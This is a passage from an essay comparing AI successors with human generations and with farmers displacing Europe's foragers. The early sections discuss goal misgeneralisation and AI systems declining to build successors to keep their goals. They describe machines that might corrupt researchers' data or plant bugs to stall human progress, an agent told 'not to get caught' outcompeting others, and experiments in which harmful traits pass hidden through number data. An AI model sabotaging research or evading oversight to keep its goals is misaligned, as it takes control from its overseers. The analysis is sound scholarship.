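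So the repairs show that an agent needn't want its successors to differ from itself, but not that its attempt to copy its goals will work. Failure to copy is the more pressing worry for machines trained on data, because their goals come out of the training and nobody writes them down.

### A machine that declines to improve itself

If a machine wants its goals to survive and can't be sure that they will, it might leave its successor unbuilt. Salib argues that this is likely. The usual arguments for fearing a more capable AI, he says, apply just as well to an AI that is thinking of building one. (He adds that words like "fear" can be metaphors here, since all that matters is that the machine acts as if it had reasons.)

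His example is a paperclip machine, AI1, that considers building a better one, AI2. If AI1 gives AI2 the task of collecting steel, AI2 may take AI1 apart for its metal. Copying AI1's objective into AI2 doesn't help if that objective counts only the paperclips that the machine itself makes, because AI2 then becomes a stronger competitor. Even if the two share a single objective, down to the same piece of code, AI1 may have learned to want something slightly different from that objective. If training rewarded it for bending metal into paperclips, it may care about bending. AI2, trained on the same objective, may discover that casting is more efficient and come to care about casting. AI1 would then see AI2 as a rival that wants the metal for the wrong purpose, even though AI2 does better on the shared objective.

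Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Salib cites an experiment that shows it. An AI learned to open chests in a virtual environment where each chest took one key and there were always more chests than keys. The researchers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Training had rewarded only opening chests, but the AI had come to treat keys as worth having in themselves.

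Whether a machine holds back from improving itself depends on which abilities it gains first. Salib considers three: seeing the risk in self-improvement, improving itself, and aligning a better machine with its own goals. He thinks they will probably arrive in that order, from easiest to hardest, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A machine with the first two abilities but not the third would stop at about human level and work on alignment, giving people a chance to solve it first. If alignment came before self-improvement, the machine could safely improve itself to the limit. But that would mean alignment was easier than improving AI, which people can already do, so people would probably solve alignment soon too.

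The argument gives the initiators an unexpected ally, but it has several weaknesses. Some improvements, such as running faster or on more processors, hardly affect a machine's goals. Salib answers that new hardware takes visible work, perhaps even a chip factory, and that a human mind running at enormous speed would soon differ from the original. The first reply is weak if the machine can rent processors that already exist. A machine with a very simple goal might also be able to pass it on easily. And machines that don't aim to preserve their goals have no reason to wait, so they could be the first to improve themselves.

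The largest gap in Salib's argument is that the machine may not get to decide whether a successor is built. Salib warns that people could push AI past human level without help from self-improving machines, or use narrow systems with no goals of their own to do the research. A company that wants a better model can also instruct the present one to help, and what a misaligned system would do with that job is a separate problem. Salib suggests that a few machines might coordinate to stop human researchers' progress, for example by corrupting their data or planting bugs in their code. If they did, the intelligence explosion would stall, but people would have lost control of their laboratories to those machines.

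### When competition chooses

The discussion so far has followed a single line of machines, each building the next. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, considers a population of AI systems that vary, compete and pass on their traits. If some designs spread faster than others, the traits of future machines depend on which designs spread, and careful copying within one line is not enough to ensure that the first machine's goals survive.

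The clearest statement of the view that the choices of the people who start the process stop mattering is an explicitly speculative story in which companies adapt AI agents to their own purposes and give them different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to win. Rivals copy it or fall behind, and people hand over more decisions and check fewer of them. Once AI systems run the development of new ones, people have less influence on the next generation, and "the intentions of the original human design will quickly become irrelevant".

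Selection can change which goals are common in a population of machines even if every machine passes on its own goals perfectly. Suppose one machine in a thousand initially has weaker limits, and that such machines spread 10 percent faster per generation than the rest. They make up about a tenth of the population after 50 generations and about 93 percent after 100.

Selection can also work like the correction in the second model, but towards a different target. Suppose two laboratories' first machines are 10 units apart in what they value. If each generation moves halfway back to its own laboratory's intentions, the two lines stay about as far apart as they began. But if each moves halfway towards whatever the market rewards, the gap shrinks to about a hundredth of a unit after ten generations, and which laboratory was more careful no longer makes a difference.

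Hendrycks also describes a scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which the original design lasts. A single company finds the method for human-level AI, sells it cheaply enough to discourage rivals, and so shapes nearly all later systems according to its researchers' intentions. This scenario shows that his conclusion depends on continued competition. If the first machine were far ahead of its rivals and acted to protect its goals, it might prevent competition, and its initiators' choices would then matter even more.

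Selection may also be slower than he expects. He thinks AI systems could modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. But selection also requires some versions to be rewarded over others, and no customer can try a thousand versions in an hour. Selection would run that fast only if the machines were mostly competing with one another, for processors or for contracts that other machines award. As long as people buy, test and restore the systems, they supply part of the selection pressure, and in Lo and Zhao's model that was enough to favour helpful machines.

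Calling the first machine's goals "irrelevant" to its successors is too strong. Land vertebrates have been evolving for more than 300 million years, and most still have four limbs because so much else in the body depends on that plan. An early choice can survive fierce competition if later designs build on it and changing it would disrupt too much else. The people who started the process would still have to hope that what survives is something they care about.

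### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on language models show that some traits pass from one model to another by a route nobody intended. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student" on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student, which began as a fresh copy of the model they had used to make the teacher, also came to prefer owls.

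The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards, although the training data contained no mention of an animal. Results were similar for other animals and for trees, and when the data was computer code instead of numbers.

Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained another teacher to write insecure code, which was already known to make models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated, then trained a student on the rest. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of a set of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of harmless teachers.

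The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so that both start from the same parameters. When their base models differed, the trait generally didn't pass. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but those two reportedly started from the same parameters. Cloud and colleagues also proved that when teacher and student share a starting point, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their content, can't move the student away from the teacher and will generally move it closer. The student is learning to respond as the teacher does, and because the two started from the same parameters, the changes that make it produce similar numbers also give it the teacher's preference for owls.

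Later work found that the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it mostly to the rare places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those places out of training largely removed the effect, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

A company that trains new models on the output of old ones may pass on a trait it wanted or a flaw it has never noticed, and inspecting the data won't reliably reveal either. The experiments cover only single steps between existing models, so they don't show whether a trait would last for a hundred steps. They do suggest that this kind of inheritance would probably stop when somebody trained a new base model from scratch, and the flaw would then be lost along with any good traits passed on the same way.

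## Human parents and children

Human families pass on values far less faithfully than a machine that keeps 99 percent of its predecessor's values, and no parent can prove that a child will turn out well. Yet in many countries old people live safely among younger adults whom they can't command or redesign. They rely on teaching, children's long dependence on adults, affection between relatives, savings and pensions, bequests, and institutions that outlive their members.

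### Childhood and teaching

A newborn can do almost nothing for herself, and she takes fifteen or twenty years to become as strong and knowledgeable as her parents. For most of that time they can intervene in almost anything she does. They lose that power gradually, and most of it is gone by the time she is an adult.

Parents can shape their children's values before the children are able to overpower them. By the time a baker's daughter is strong enough to throw her mother out of the shop, her mother has had two decades to bring her up not to. Mistakes in her upbringing also show early, while they do little harm. A mother who catches her six-year-old taking coins from the till has years to correct it.

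Teaching lets the older generation set values for the young. It also gives the older generation some power to intervene, because the senior members of a trade decide who may join it. Most of a child's teachers are not her parents, so the old shape the young partly as a group. A couple whose son ignores them may still see their values survive in a neighbour's children. Teaching fails when the young don't trust their teachers, or when what the old know is no longer useful.

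### How much parents pass on

The sociologist Vern Bengtson began one of the longest records of what children keep from their parents in 1970, when he started surveying families in Southern California. He found them through men enrolled in the region's largest health-maintenance organisation, a kind of medical insurer. The first survey covered 2,044 members of 358 three-generation families, according to Warner's review *Patience May Be Rewarded*, and more than 3,500 people had taken part by the eighth survey in 2005.

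Almost seven in ten young adults had the same religion as their parents in 1970, and six in ten did in 2005, as Saylor (2023) reports in *Families and Faith*, a summary of Bengtson's book. Some groups saw much steeper falls. Religion Watch (2013) reports a drop from 70 to 62 percent for evangelicals, but of more than 27 percentage points for mainline Protestants and 41 for Catholics. The share of people in the study with no religion rose from 11 to 36 percent. By 2005, nearly 60 percent of the young adults without a religion had followed their parents in having none, Warner notes. They count as matching their parents, which probably kept the average up.

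Much of the resemblance disappears over two generations. Bengtson told Ziettlow (2013), in *Religion Runs in the Family*, that almost four in ten grandchildren shared their grandparents' religious tradition. If six in ten children share their parents' tradition, and nobody returns to a tradition their parents left, 36 percent of grandchildren will share their grandparents' tradition. So on this measure, grandparents seem to add little beyond their influence on the parents.

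The results are slightly different for strength of religious feeling. The sociologist Merril Silverstein studied the same families in *Religious Continuity and Discontinuity in Three-Generation Families*, scoring 257 grandparents in 1971, 341 parents in 1988 and 565 grandchildren in 2005. Each score combined attendance, intensity, literal belief and the importance a person gave religion in public life. A parent one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) more religious than average had children about 0.38 of a standard deviation more religious, after allowing for the grandparents. The figure from grandparents to parents was 0.32. Grandparents' total effect on grandchildren was 0.22, of which 0.12 went through the parents and 0.10 was direct. If later generations followed the same pattern, the grandparents' effect on their great-great-grandchildren would be about 0.07.

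Values can drift across generations even when parents and children are highly correlated. If every child were exactly ten points less religious than her parents, the correlation would be perfect, but religion would still vanish after enough generations. Something like this may have happened in the families Bengtson studied. Parents and children were more closely correlated in 2005 than in 1970 on religious intensity and the importance of religion in public life, according to Deseret News' *Faith in the family* (2013), even though many more people had no religion by then.

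Bengtson found that warm parents, especially fathers, were the most successful at passing on their faith, and that forbidding children to experiment tended to backfire. *Transmission of Religiosity Across Generations* (Silverstein, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared 8,341 pairs of parents and children from the same study between 1971 and 2016. Parents passed on less religion to stepchildren than to biological or adopted children, less when parent and child were not close, and less to baby boomers than to the cohort before them. *Tracing the Religious Life Course* (Silverstein, Hwang and Blankholm, 2020) followed 385 baby boomers into old age and found that how religious their parents had been in 1971 still affected how religious they were.

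Genes could account for some of the resemblance, but adopted children also tend to resemble their adoptive parents in religiousness and political conservatism, so upbringing matters too. Bengtson's sample raises a bigger doubt. Warner points out that the families in it were disproportionately white, unionised, and working or middle class, and that by 2005 poorer and less educated people were seriously underrepresented. Families that had fallen apart were also less likely to be included from the start. The figures may therefore be too high for the country as a whole.

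Political scientists have a similar record, which began in 1965 with a national sample of more than 1,600 American high school seniors and their parents. Researchers surveyed them again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and eventually added the seniors' children. ICPSR's *Passing political views to the next generation* describes an analysis by Clinton Jenkins, who found that parents with consistently liberal or conservative views were significantly more likely to pass them on than parents with mixed views. This may be because children find it easier to copy a pattern than a list of unrelated opinions.

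The older generation therefore has some influence over the values of the younger one, but not much within any one family. Someone whose safety depended on her great-grandchildren sharing her beliefs would be at risk.

### How a society changes its mind

Parents who fail to pass on their opinions usually keep them. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) examined 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults. Interviewers asked the same people the same questions three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

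Suppose a woman changes her answer between the first and second interviews. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer should match her second. If her opinion is settled, and one of her first two answers came from a slip or a passing mood, her third answer is as likely to match the first as the second.

One question was whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If none of them had really changed their minds, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. Their count is cautious, but the total is still under 2 percent, or 37 people, if everyone who really changed kept the new answer and the rest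 split evenly.

Of the 183 items, 75 showed no sign of lasting change. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, the share of people who changed lastingly was below 1 percent for most items and never above 5 percent. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed any lasting change.

If adults rarely change their minds, a society's opinions must change mainly through *cohort replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views slowly take their place. If adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80, about 1.6 percent die each year, and replacing half takes just over thirty years.

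Replacement probably doesn't explain all of the change, though. More than 40 percent of American adults supported a ban on interracial marriage in 1972, but three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. If support had been equally common at every age and nobody had changed their mind, about a fifth of adults would still have supported the ban, even if nobody who joined the adult population after 1972 did. Older people were probably more likely to support it, which would lower that figure, but some people almost certainly changed their minds.

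Kiley and Vaisey's method is also weak at detecting such a change, because it misses a shift that moves everybody in the same direction by the same amount. Small changes add up as well. If 1 or 2 percent of people changed lastingly every two years, never the same people twice, between a quarter and a half would have changed after fifty years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer-running panels and argued that early life leaves a strong imprint and that people also keep changing in adulthood. *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades* reports a sizeable drop in religiosity among a group of British parents between 2000 and 2019.

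At 70, someone whose opinions settled at 25 is older than more than four fifths of adults, and many of them disagree with her. She has had 45 years to get used to this, and throughout that time she has had a vote and friends her own age who share her views. The pace of this change depends on how quickly people are born and die, so anyone who predicts faster value change has to explain what would overcome that limit.

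### Affection, savings and pensions

A daughter may look after her mother in old age because she loves her. Affection between relatives gives the old security without a contract or a court. It doesn't help people who have no children or have quarrelled with them, and it rarely extends to distant generations. A person gets half her genes from each parent, about a quarter from each grandparent, and about a thousandth from any one ancestor ten generations back. Few people feel much for ancestors or descendants that distant.

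Savings give security that doesn't depend on anyone's love. However, a retired person still needs younger people to accept her shares or banknotes in exchange for food and nursing. Her savings fail if inflation destroys their value, her bank collapses, or a government takes them.

Many state pensions are paid from the contributions of today's workers, not from savings, and those workers expect the next generation to pay for theirs. With four workers for each pensioner, a contribution of 10 percent of wages pays for a pension of 40 percent of the average wage. With two workers per pensioner, either the pension halves or the contribution doubles. Young workers could vote to abolish pensions, but they would be giving up their own as well.

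Detroit shows how a pension promise can weaken without disappearing. Michigan's constitution treats public pensions as contracts and bars the state and its cities from reducing them, so retired workers' pensions seemed safe when Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013. That December, a federal judge ruled that bankruptcy law allowed the city to cut them anyway.

Under the final plan, retired civilian workers lost 4.5 percent of their monthly pensions and all future yearly increases. Some lost more because the city also took back interest it had credited to their savings accounts. Retired police officers and firefighters kept their basic pensions but got smaller yearly increases. The city also cut most of what it had promised for retirees' health care. The loss of yearly increases could easily matter more than the 4.5 percent. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, a fixed payment loses about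 a third of its buying power in twenty years.

This was a difference of degree, because the mechanisms hadn't stopped working. The payments continued, a court heard the retirees, and they voted on the plan. But the constitution alone didn't protect them. They escaped deeper cuts largely because the state, charitable foundations and supporters of the city's art museum pledged more than $800 million, partly to stop the city from selling the museum's collection. Legal security therefore depends on the payer's ability to pay and on what others are willing to add.

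### Property after death

A bequest gives an old person some influence while she is alive, since relatives who hope to inherit have a reason to visit. It can also give her a kind of value-setting after her death. The baker could leave her building in a trust, where trustees manage property for others, and tell the trustees to rent it only to bakers. This can work even if her heirs don't share her values, but it depends on living trustees and courts to carry out her instructions, and she can't change those instructions if they turn out to be foolish.

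English landowners tried for centuries to make such control permanent. Under the *fee tail*, land had to pass down the owner's direct line, so each holder could use it for life but couldn't sell it away from the next heir. By the late fifteenth century, lawyers had found a way around this, called the common recovery. The holder had an accomplice sue him for the land and deliberately lost the case, and the judgment freed the land from the restriction.

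Families responded with the strict settlement, in which a father would offer his grown son an income if the son agreed to tie up the land again for another generation. The dead could keep control of the land this way only if each new heir could be persuaded to agree.

English judges set a general limit, the *rule against perpetuities*, in a series of cases between the 1680s and 1833. If a future gift depends on a condition, it must be certain from the start that somebody will either become entitled to the gift or lose the chance no later than 21 years after the death of some person alive when it was made. Lawyers call this period "a life in being plus 21 years".

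If the baker's will leaves the shop to her first grandchild to reach 21, the gift is valid. All her children are alive when she dies, and every grandchild will be born in the lifetime of one of them (the law makes an allowance for pregnancy), so any grandchild who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of the last child's death. If she instead leaves the shop to the first of her descendants to win a national baking prize, the gift is void under the traditional rule, because the win might come two hundred years later. It is void even if a granddaughter wins the prize next spring. Lawyers have found the rule so hard to apply that, as *Property law* recounts, California's supreme court decided in 1961 that a lawyer who accidentally broke it when drafting a will had not committed malpractice.

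The period roughly matches the overlap between generations. A person can control property during the lifetimes of people she might have known, and then for long enough for a child to grow up. ABA Journal's *States’ Repeal of Rule Against Perpetuities Creates US Aristocracy, Law Prof Says* cites law professor Ray Madoff's estimate that in practice the rule limited family trusts to about 90 years. A 1986 American model law uses a flat 90 years instead, and lets courts wait to see what happens rather than strike down a gift over a remote possibility. England has allowed 125 years for new trusts since 2010.

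Many American states have gone further. Dukeminier, in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust*, counted at least seventeen jurisdictions that had abolished the rule for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts, and blamed this mainly on a federal tax on transfers that skip a generation. The tax exempts a set amount per person, which eventually reached $3.5 million. Money put in a trust under the exemption can stay free of the tax for as long as the trust lasts, so wealthy families want trusts that never end, and states have competed for their business. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, calls these trusts a rapidly growing and vastly underreported problem, and looks for solutions in the old remedies for the fee tail.

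Even a perpetual trust gives the person who set it up little control over the future. It may keep a fortune together for three hundred years, but the trustees will be strangers to her, and a future legislature can tax the trust or change the law. The rule against perpetuities also shows that societies have long thought it right to limit how far the dead can set values for the living, who had to be able to use the land for purposes their ancestors hadn't thought of.

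### Institutions that outlive their members

Courts, churches, universities and pension funds pass obligations on to people who did not make the original promises. Most of the Detroit officials who promised the pensions had left by 2013, but the city still owed the debt. Such institutions give older people security. They also give them some influence over the values of younger people, because newcomers learn how things work from those already there.

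Institutional continuity depends on replacing people a few at a time. On a court of nine judges with staggered eighteen-year terms, one judge leaves every two years, and each new judge joins eight who already know the court's habits. If all nine left on the same day, the building and the rulebook would remain, but nobody would be left to explain which rules people took seriously. Institutions also fail when they run out of money, as Detroit did, or when those in charge stop feeling bound by old promises.

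### Why the old can usually live with it

Of the five features used to compare transitions, the small power gap between neighbouring generations does the most to make generational change bearable for the old. Shared values help, but parents pass on too few of their values for pensioners to rely on them. The young need experienced people for a while, but that doesn't explain why an 85-year-old woman who no longer works and has no knowledge they need can still collect her pension. People also have time to correct mistakes, largely because no new generation is powerful enough to impose whatever it wants in its first year.

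Two individuals can differ greatly in strength, and a healthy 40-year-old could easily overpower a frail woman of 85. She is protected because he can't overpower everyone else. The neighbours, police officers and judges who would take her side are as strong as he is, and many are older. This protection is weakest where nobody is watching, so old people can suffer abuse at home even in countries with excellent courts.

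The second factor is the long overlap between generations. It gives the old time to teach the young, keeps people of every age in the same institutions, and lets workers see what happens to pensioners before they become pensioners themselves. But the overlap would not be reassuring if the power gap between generations were large.

Much of this comes from biology. A grown child has roughly the same kind of body and brain as her parents, and schooling can't make her a thousand times as capable as they are. She starts life helpless, takes about twenty years to grow up, can't copy herself, usually cares about the people who raised her, and eventually ages. A machine successor need not share any of these traits. It might be more capable than its makers on its first day, before they learn what its goals are, and a company could be running thousands of copies within a week.

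Hanson proposes to extend pensions, courts and property law to machines, but people developed these institutions for a population in which the strong expect to become weak. A machine that never ages would lack a worker's reason to pay into a pension system, though it might have a similar reason if it expected to share the world with its own stronger successors.

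## Farmers and foragers

An old person is usually safe among younger adults because they aren't much more powerful than she is. European foragers lost that kind of protection when farmers arrived, because the farmers were a successor population with a large advantage in capability. In most places, the farmers had come from elsewhere.

Guive Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farming gets more food out of the same land, so farming societies could support more people than bands of hunter-gatherers and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Individual farmers were often worse off, with poorer food and more disease. For example, if a valley can feed either 50 foragers or 1,000 farmers, the foragers may be taller and healthier but still face a farming community twenty times the size of their own.

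Crops and livestock from southwest Asia began to spread about 11,000 years ago and took some 5,000 years to reach Denmark. That is very slow compared with an intelligence explosion, but a change that takes thousands of years to cross a continent can still reach any one place suddenly.

### Replacement in Denmark

*100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) analyses DNA from 100 skeletons that span about 7,300 years. It also uses chemical traces in the bones to determine whether each person lived mainly on seafood or on food from the land, and pollen from a lake to work out when people cleared the forest.

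For about 4,500 years, the people of Denmark were a single continuous population of hunters, fishers and gatherers. Their stone tools changed more than once and they learned to make pottery, but their DNA shows no sign of newcomers. By the end of that period, farmers had been living to the south for over a thousand years, and the two groups seem to have traded axes.

Around 5,900 years ago, ancestry, diet and vegetation in Denmark changed together. The newcomers descended largely from the early farmers of Anatolia, in present-day Turkey. Between 10 and 35 percent of their ancestry came from foragers, but most of that came from groups their ancestors had mixed with before reaching Denmark. Only some of the farmers, mostly later ones, had ancestry from Denmark's own foragers, and it made up less than about 10 percent of their total.

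A few foragers lived on beside the farmers. One of them, Dragsholm Man, had purely local forager ancestry, but he ate like a farmer and was buried with a farmer's goods. Allentoft and colleagues think people like him survived for decades and perhaps centuries. They don't know how the rest of the foragers disappeared.

The foragers' small genetic contribution doesn't prove that the farmers killed anyone. If ten farmers arrive for every forager and everybody intermarries, the foragers supply about 9 percent of later ancestry without any violence. But then everybody would soon have some forager ancestry, and many of the farmers had none that researchers could detect, so the two groups probably lived mostly apart. It is also hard to tell how sudden the "abrupt" replacement was. The likely dates for the earliest farmer in the sample, a woman found in a bog, cover almost 180 years, so a replacement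 that took several generations could look like a single event.

The farmers lasted between 876 and 1,100 years before people with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas replaced them in turn. Later Danes got about 60 to 85 percent of their ancestry from steppe groups and only 3 to 18 percent from local farmers. This time the bones show no change in diet, so the newcomers may have had no great advantage in producing food. Allentoft and colleagues point to signs of violence and suggest that plague and population decline may have weakened the farmers beforehand. A power gap can open when the older population shrinks, as well as when the new one learns to do something better.

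### Mixing in the Rhine delta

Forager ancestry stayed high some three thousand years longer in the wetlands, river valleys and coasts of what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany than in most of Europe. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) draws this finding from the genomes of 112 people who lived in the region between about 10,500 and 3,700 years ago. The spread of farmers replaced 70 to 100 percent of local ancestry in Europe as a whole, but forager ancestry in this region settled at around 40 to 50 percent.

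Ten of the skeletons date from about 6,000 years ago, when people there first took up some farming. A mother and daughter had only forager ancestry. The other eight had between 37 and 84 percent forager ancestry, and two of them came from the same site as the mother and daughter.

The farmer ancestry in this mixed population came mainly from women. A man gets his Y chromosome from his father, and everyone gets mitochondrial DNA from their mother. All 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men had Y chromosomes typical of earlier foragers, while 50 of 71 mitochondrial lines came from farmers. Olalde and colleagues conclude that forager communities took in farmer women, who probably brought knowledge of farming, though DNA can't show whether the women came willingly.

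The landscape may explain why these foragers did so well. Early farming suited the dry, fertile soils further south, while the wetlands were full of fish and game. People in the delta grew some crops but kept hunting and fishing. A farming village had a large advantage over a forager camp on good soil, but a much smaller one in a marsh.

This arrangement ended around 4,500 years ago, when men and women with largely steppe ancestry settled in the delta and mixed with the locals. The locals contributed only 13 to 18 percent of the resulting population's ancestry. People from this new population then moved to Britain, where their ancestry replaced at least 90 percent of the local farmers' ancestry.

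Like the delta, the lower Dnipro region in Ukraine was an exception to the European pattern. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, which examines 56 individuals from central and eastern Europe, finds that people there kept the same ancestry for 4,000 years, until the end of the Neolithic.

### Descent and displacement

In succession by *descent*, the foragers' successors are their own children and grandchildren. An old fisherman in the delta might have seen his son marry a farmer's daughter and his grandchildren keep cattle. He couldn't stop them, and some of what he cared about probably meant little to them. But he had helped bring them up, they had reasons to feed him, and any power farming brought went partly to his family.

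A few centuries later, a Danish fisherman may have watched strangers clear the forest behind his beach. They had learned nothing from him and owed him nothing. Such *displacement* removes teaching, family affection and inheritance together. If the test is whether these mechanisms still work, displacement differs in kind from ordinary generational change, even if it happens slowly.

Individuals can sometimes join the group that displaces their own. Farmers displaced Dragsholm Man's people, but he seems to have found a place among them by living as they did.

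Customs can also pass to people who aren't descendants. After newcomers replaced most of the population of Britain, people went on using Stonehenge and other old monuments. Olalde and colleagues report that local traditions lasted for some time between about 2450 and 2200 BCE. In the terms used for parents and children, the monument builders had some success at value-setting, but this did little for their security because hardly any of their descendants were there to benefit.

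### Which one a machine population resembles

Those who think of machines as descendants can point out that machines get their ideas from people. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that even AI systems that don't share human preferences will probably learn from human data, and will therefore share most of our social and moral concepts. Barnett would be happy to give such systems some control of the future, just as he would human children. Denmark's first farmers had learned little or nothing from the foragers they replaced, whereas a language model learns almost everything from text that people wrote. Machines also start out inside human companies and households, not as a separate people with their own economy.

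The argument for displacement begins with the claim that people and machines can't merge the way the delta's foragers and farmers did. Those two populations merged because they could have children together, and after enough generations they were no longer separate groups. People and machines can't have children together, and a person can't become a machine the way Dragsholm Man became a farmer. A person can learn to work with AI tools, but that protects her only while a person with a machine does better than the machine alone.

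Sharing concepts with their successors also protects people less than sharing grandchildren with them. A farmer could understand that a forager considered a fishing ground hers and still take it.

*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks's argument that selection favours selfish AI, suggests that domestication might be a better comparison. Farmers chose which animals bred, and ended up with cattle easier to live with than their wild ancestors. The paper argues that when people plan the selection of AI systems intelligently, even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish ones. It agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

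On present evidence, machines seem to get their values much as descendants do, but people would probably have little more protection from them than from newcomers. Britain's monuments show that a population can carry on a culture without protecting the people who created it. A machine population might carefully preserve human literature, law and music and still have no particular reason to leave people their land or electricity.

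### Nobody chose farming

Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, draws a different lesson from the same history in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*. He argues that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never had the control over its future that people often say AI could make it lose. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace foraging, that states would grow more complex, that slavery would become common or that disease would take off. Nobody chose the modern world either. As long as competition is strong, or customs drift a good deal at random, no generation really gets to choose the future. He allows for exceptions such as the early Christians, whose influence was fairly lasting.

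Assadi explains how competition can leave people without a choice even if nearly all of them would choose the same thing. A band could refuse to farm, but if its neighbours farmed, they would multiply until they wanted the band's land, and the band would then have to move away, die or start farming. Stone Age people could have prevented this only by agreeing across whole continents, which they had no means of doing. Assadi calls the result an "evolutionary future", one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen.

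One objection is that farming gave people more control over their lives. Roots of Progress' *The Surrender of the Gods, Part 1* calls it a major leap in human agency, because people now ate what they had sown and could invest in permanent homes. It also grants that the first farmers had little choice about farming and were probably worse nourished than hunter-gatherers. These claims are compatible, because a family could gain control over its next harvest even if nobody controlled whether farming spread across the world.

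The genetic record puts some limits on Garfinkel's claim. Farming reached Denmark's foragers only after a delay of more than a thousand years. Allentoft and colleagues call the delay a mystery, but rich fishing may have supported so many foragers that they could defend their territory. If so, some thirty successive generations had real influence over how their region developed, though none could have guaranteed it to the next. Assadi allows for this kind of case, since a strong advantage for defenders is one of three conditions that he thinks might let people ignore competitive pressure. The other two are a world government and close cooperation between states.

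Garfinkel also doubts that changes in values did much to drive this history. He thinks people's values changed largely because their technology and economy had, not that people first grew fond of hierarchy and then took up farming. He guesses that the average society of 1000 CE would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BCE if technology and the economy had stood still. One commenter answered that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even where the climate and crops were similar. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last a very long time, but still thought technology mattered more over long enough periods.

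### Three sharper worries

Since "losing control of the future" is so ambiguous, Garfinkel offers three more precise things that people might fear if AI goes badly:

1. Even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
2. Future people will be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
3. Humanity will miss a rare chance to take control of its future, which it could have done by coordinating strongly and then locking certain things in.

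He illustrates the loss of influence over one's own life with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they clearly have much less control over their own lives. Dragsholm Man differs from foragers who lost their land in the same way. None of them could stop the spread of farming, but Dragsholm Man apparently still had a home and enough to eat.

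Garfinkel points out that missing the chance to determine the future is a loss only if the people who would have taken it would choose something better than what happens otherwise. That is far from certain. If a council of early farmers had been able to determine the future, it might have made slavery permanent.

All three could also happen with AI systems that do roughly what their users want. Garfinkel compares a failure to coordinate over AI with the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. That failure had much more to do with politics than with how engineers had designed the bombs. He concludes that someone could have all these worries and still doubt that the technical problem of aligning AI is central to them. He doesn't offer this as a reason to dismiss alignment research, though he thinks it might raise the relative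 value of work on cooperation.

### A chance that nobody has used yet

One reply to Garfinkel in the same discussion is that misaligned AI could deprive humanity of the *potential* to control its future, just as a woman who has never voted loses the chance to vote if the government abolishes elections. This reply is consistent with everything Garfinkel says about farming and requires only the further claim that people could someday gain control.

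Assadi gives some reasons to think they could. AI systems needn't age or die, so a society that relied on them to make decisions and enforce laws might avoid the change in values that comes with each new generation. They could store complicated values with very few errors, and people might be able to reset a system whose goals had drifted. Foragers had nothing like this. But by Assadi's standard, humanity would have chosen its future if "some group of humans" had once decided what goals to give the machines. Everyone else might have no more say than a forager had about farming.

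Another commenter goes further and suggests that AI is the "first and last opportunity" for control. On this view, humanity has never had meaningful control of its future, but AI will now take control one way or another, so people can shape the future only by shaping that transition. The commenter concedes that this is less likely than AI being one opportunity among several, but argues that it would matter so much more if true that most work on AI risk could reasonably bet on it.

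The weak part of this argument is the claim that AI will take control. If many AI systems compete as farming societies did, they may not choose the future any more than people have, and there could still be a chance to coordinate later. But people who had lost their power by then couldn't use that chance, so the present one might be their last.

Another objection, from one commenter, is that AI, even without causing extinction, makes possible futures that people today would endorse much less than whatever later humans would otherwise have chosen. Garfinkel agreed, but thought the same had been true of farming by foragers' standards. He also conceded that the results of AI could be much worse by our present values than those of farming were by the foragers'. Human biology strongly biases what people value, and AI systems needn't share those biases, so he considers AI a natural focus for anyone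 who worries that future agents will have very different and bad values.

Finally, he separates the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether people will have less freedom to choose it. Neither the foragers of Denmark nor those of the Rhine delta had any say in whether Europe took up farming, but their outcomes were very different. For well over a thousand years, the people who farmed in the delta were largely descended from its foragers, while Denmark's farmers were mostly descended from other people.

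## Hanson and Chalmers on descendants who live faster

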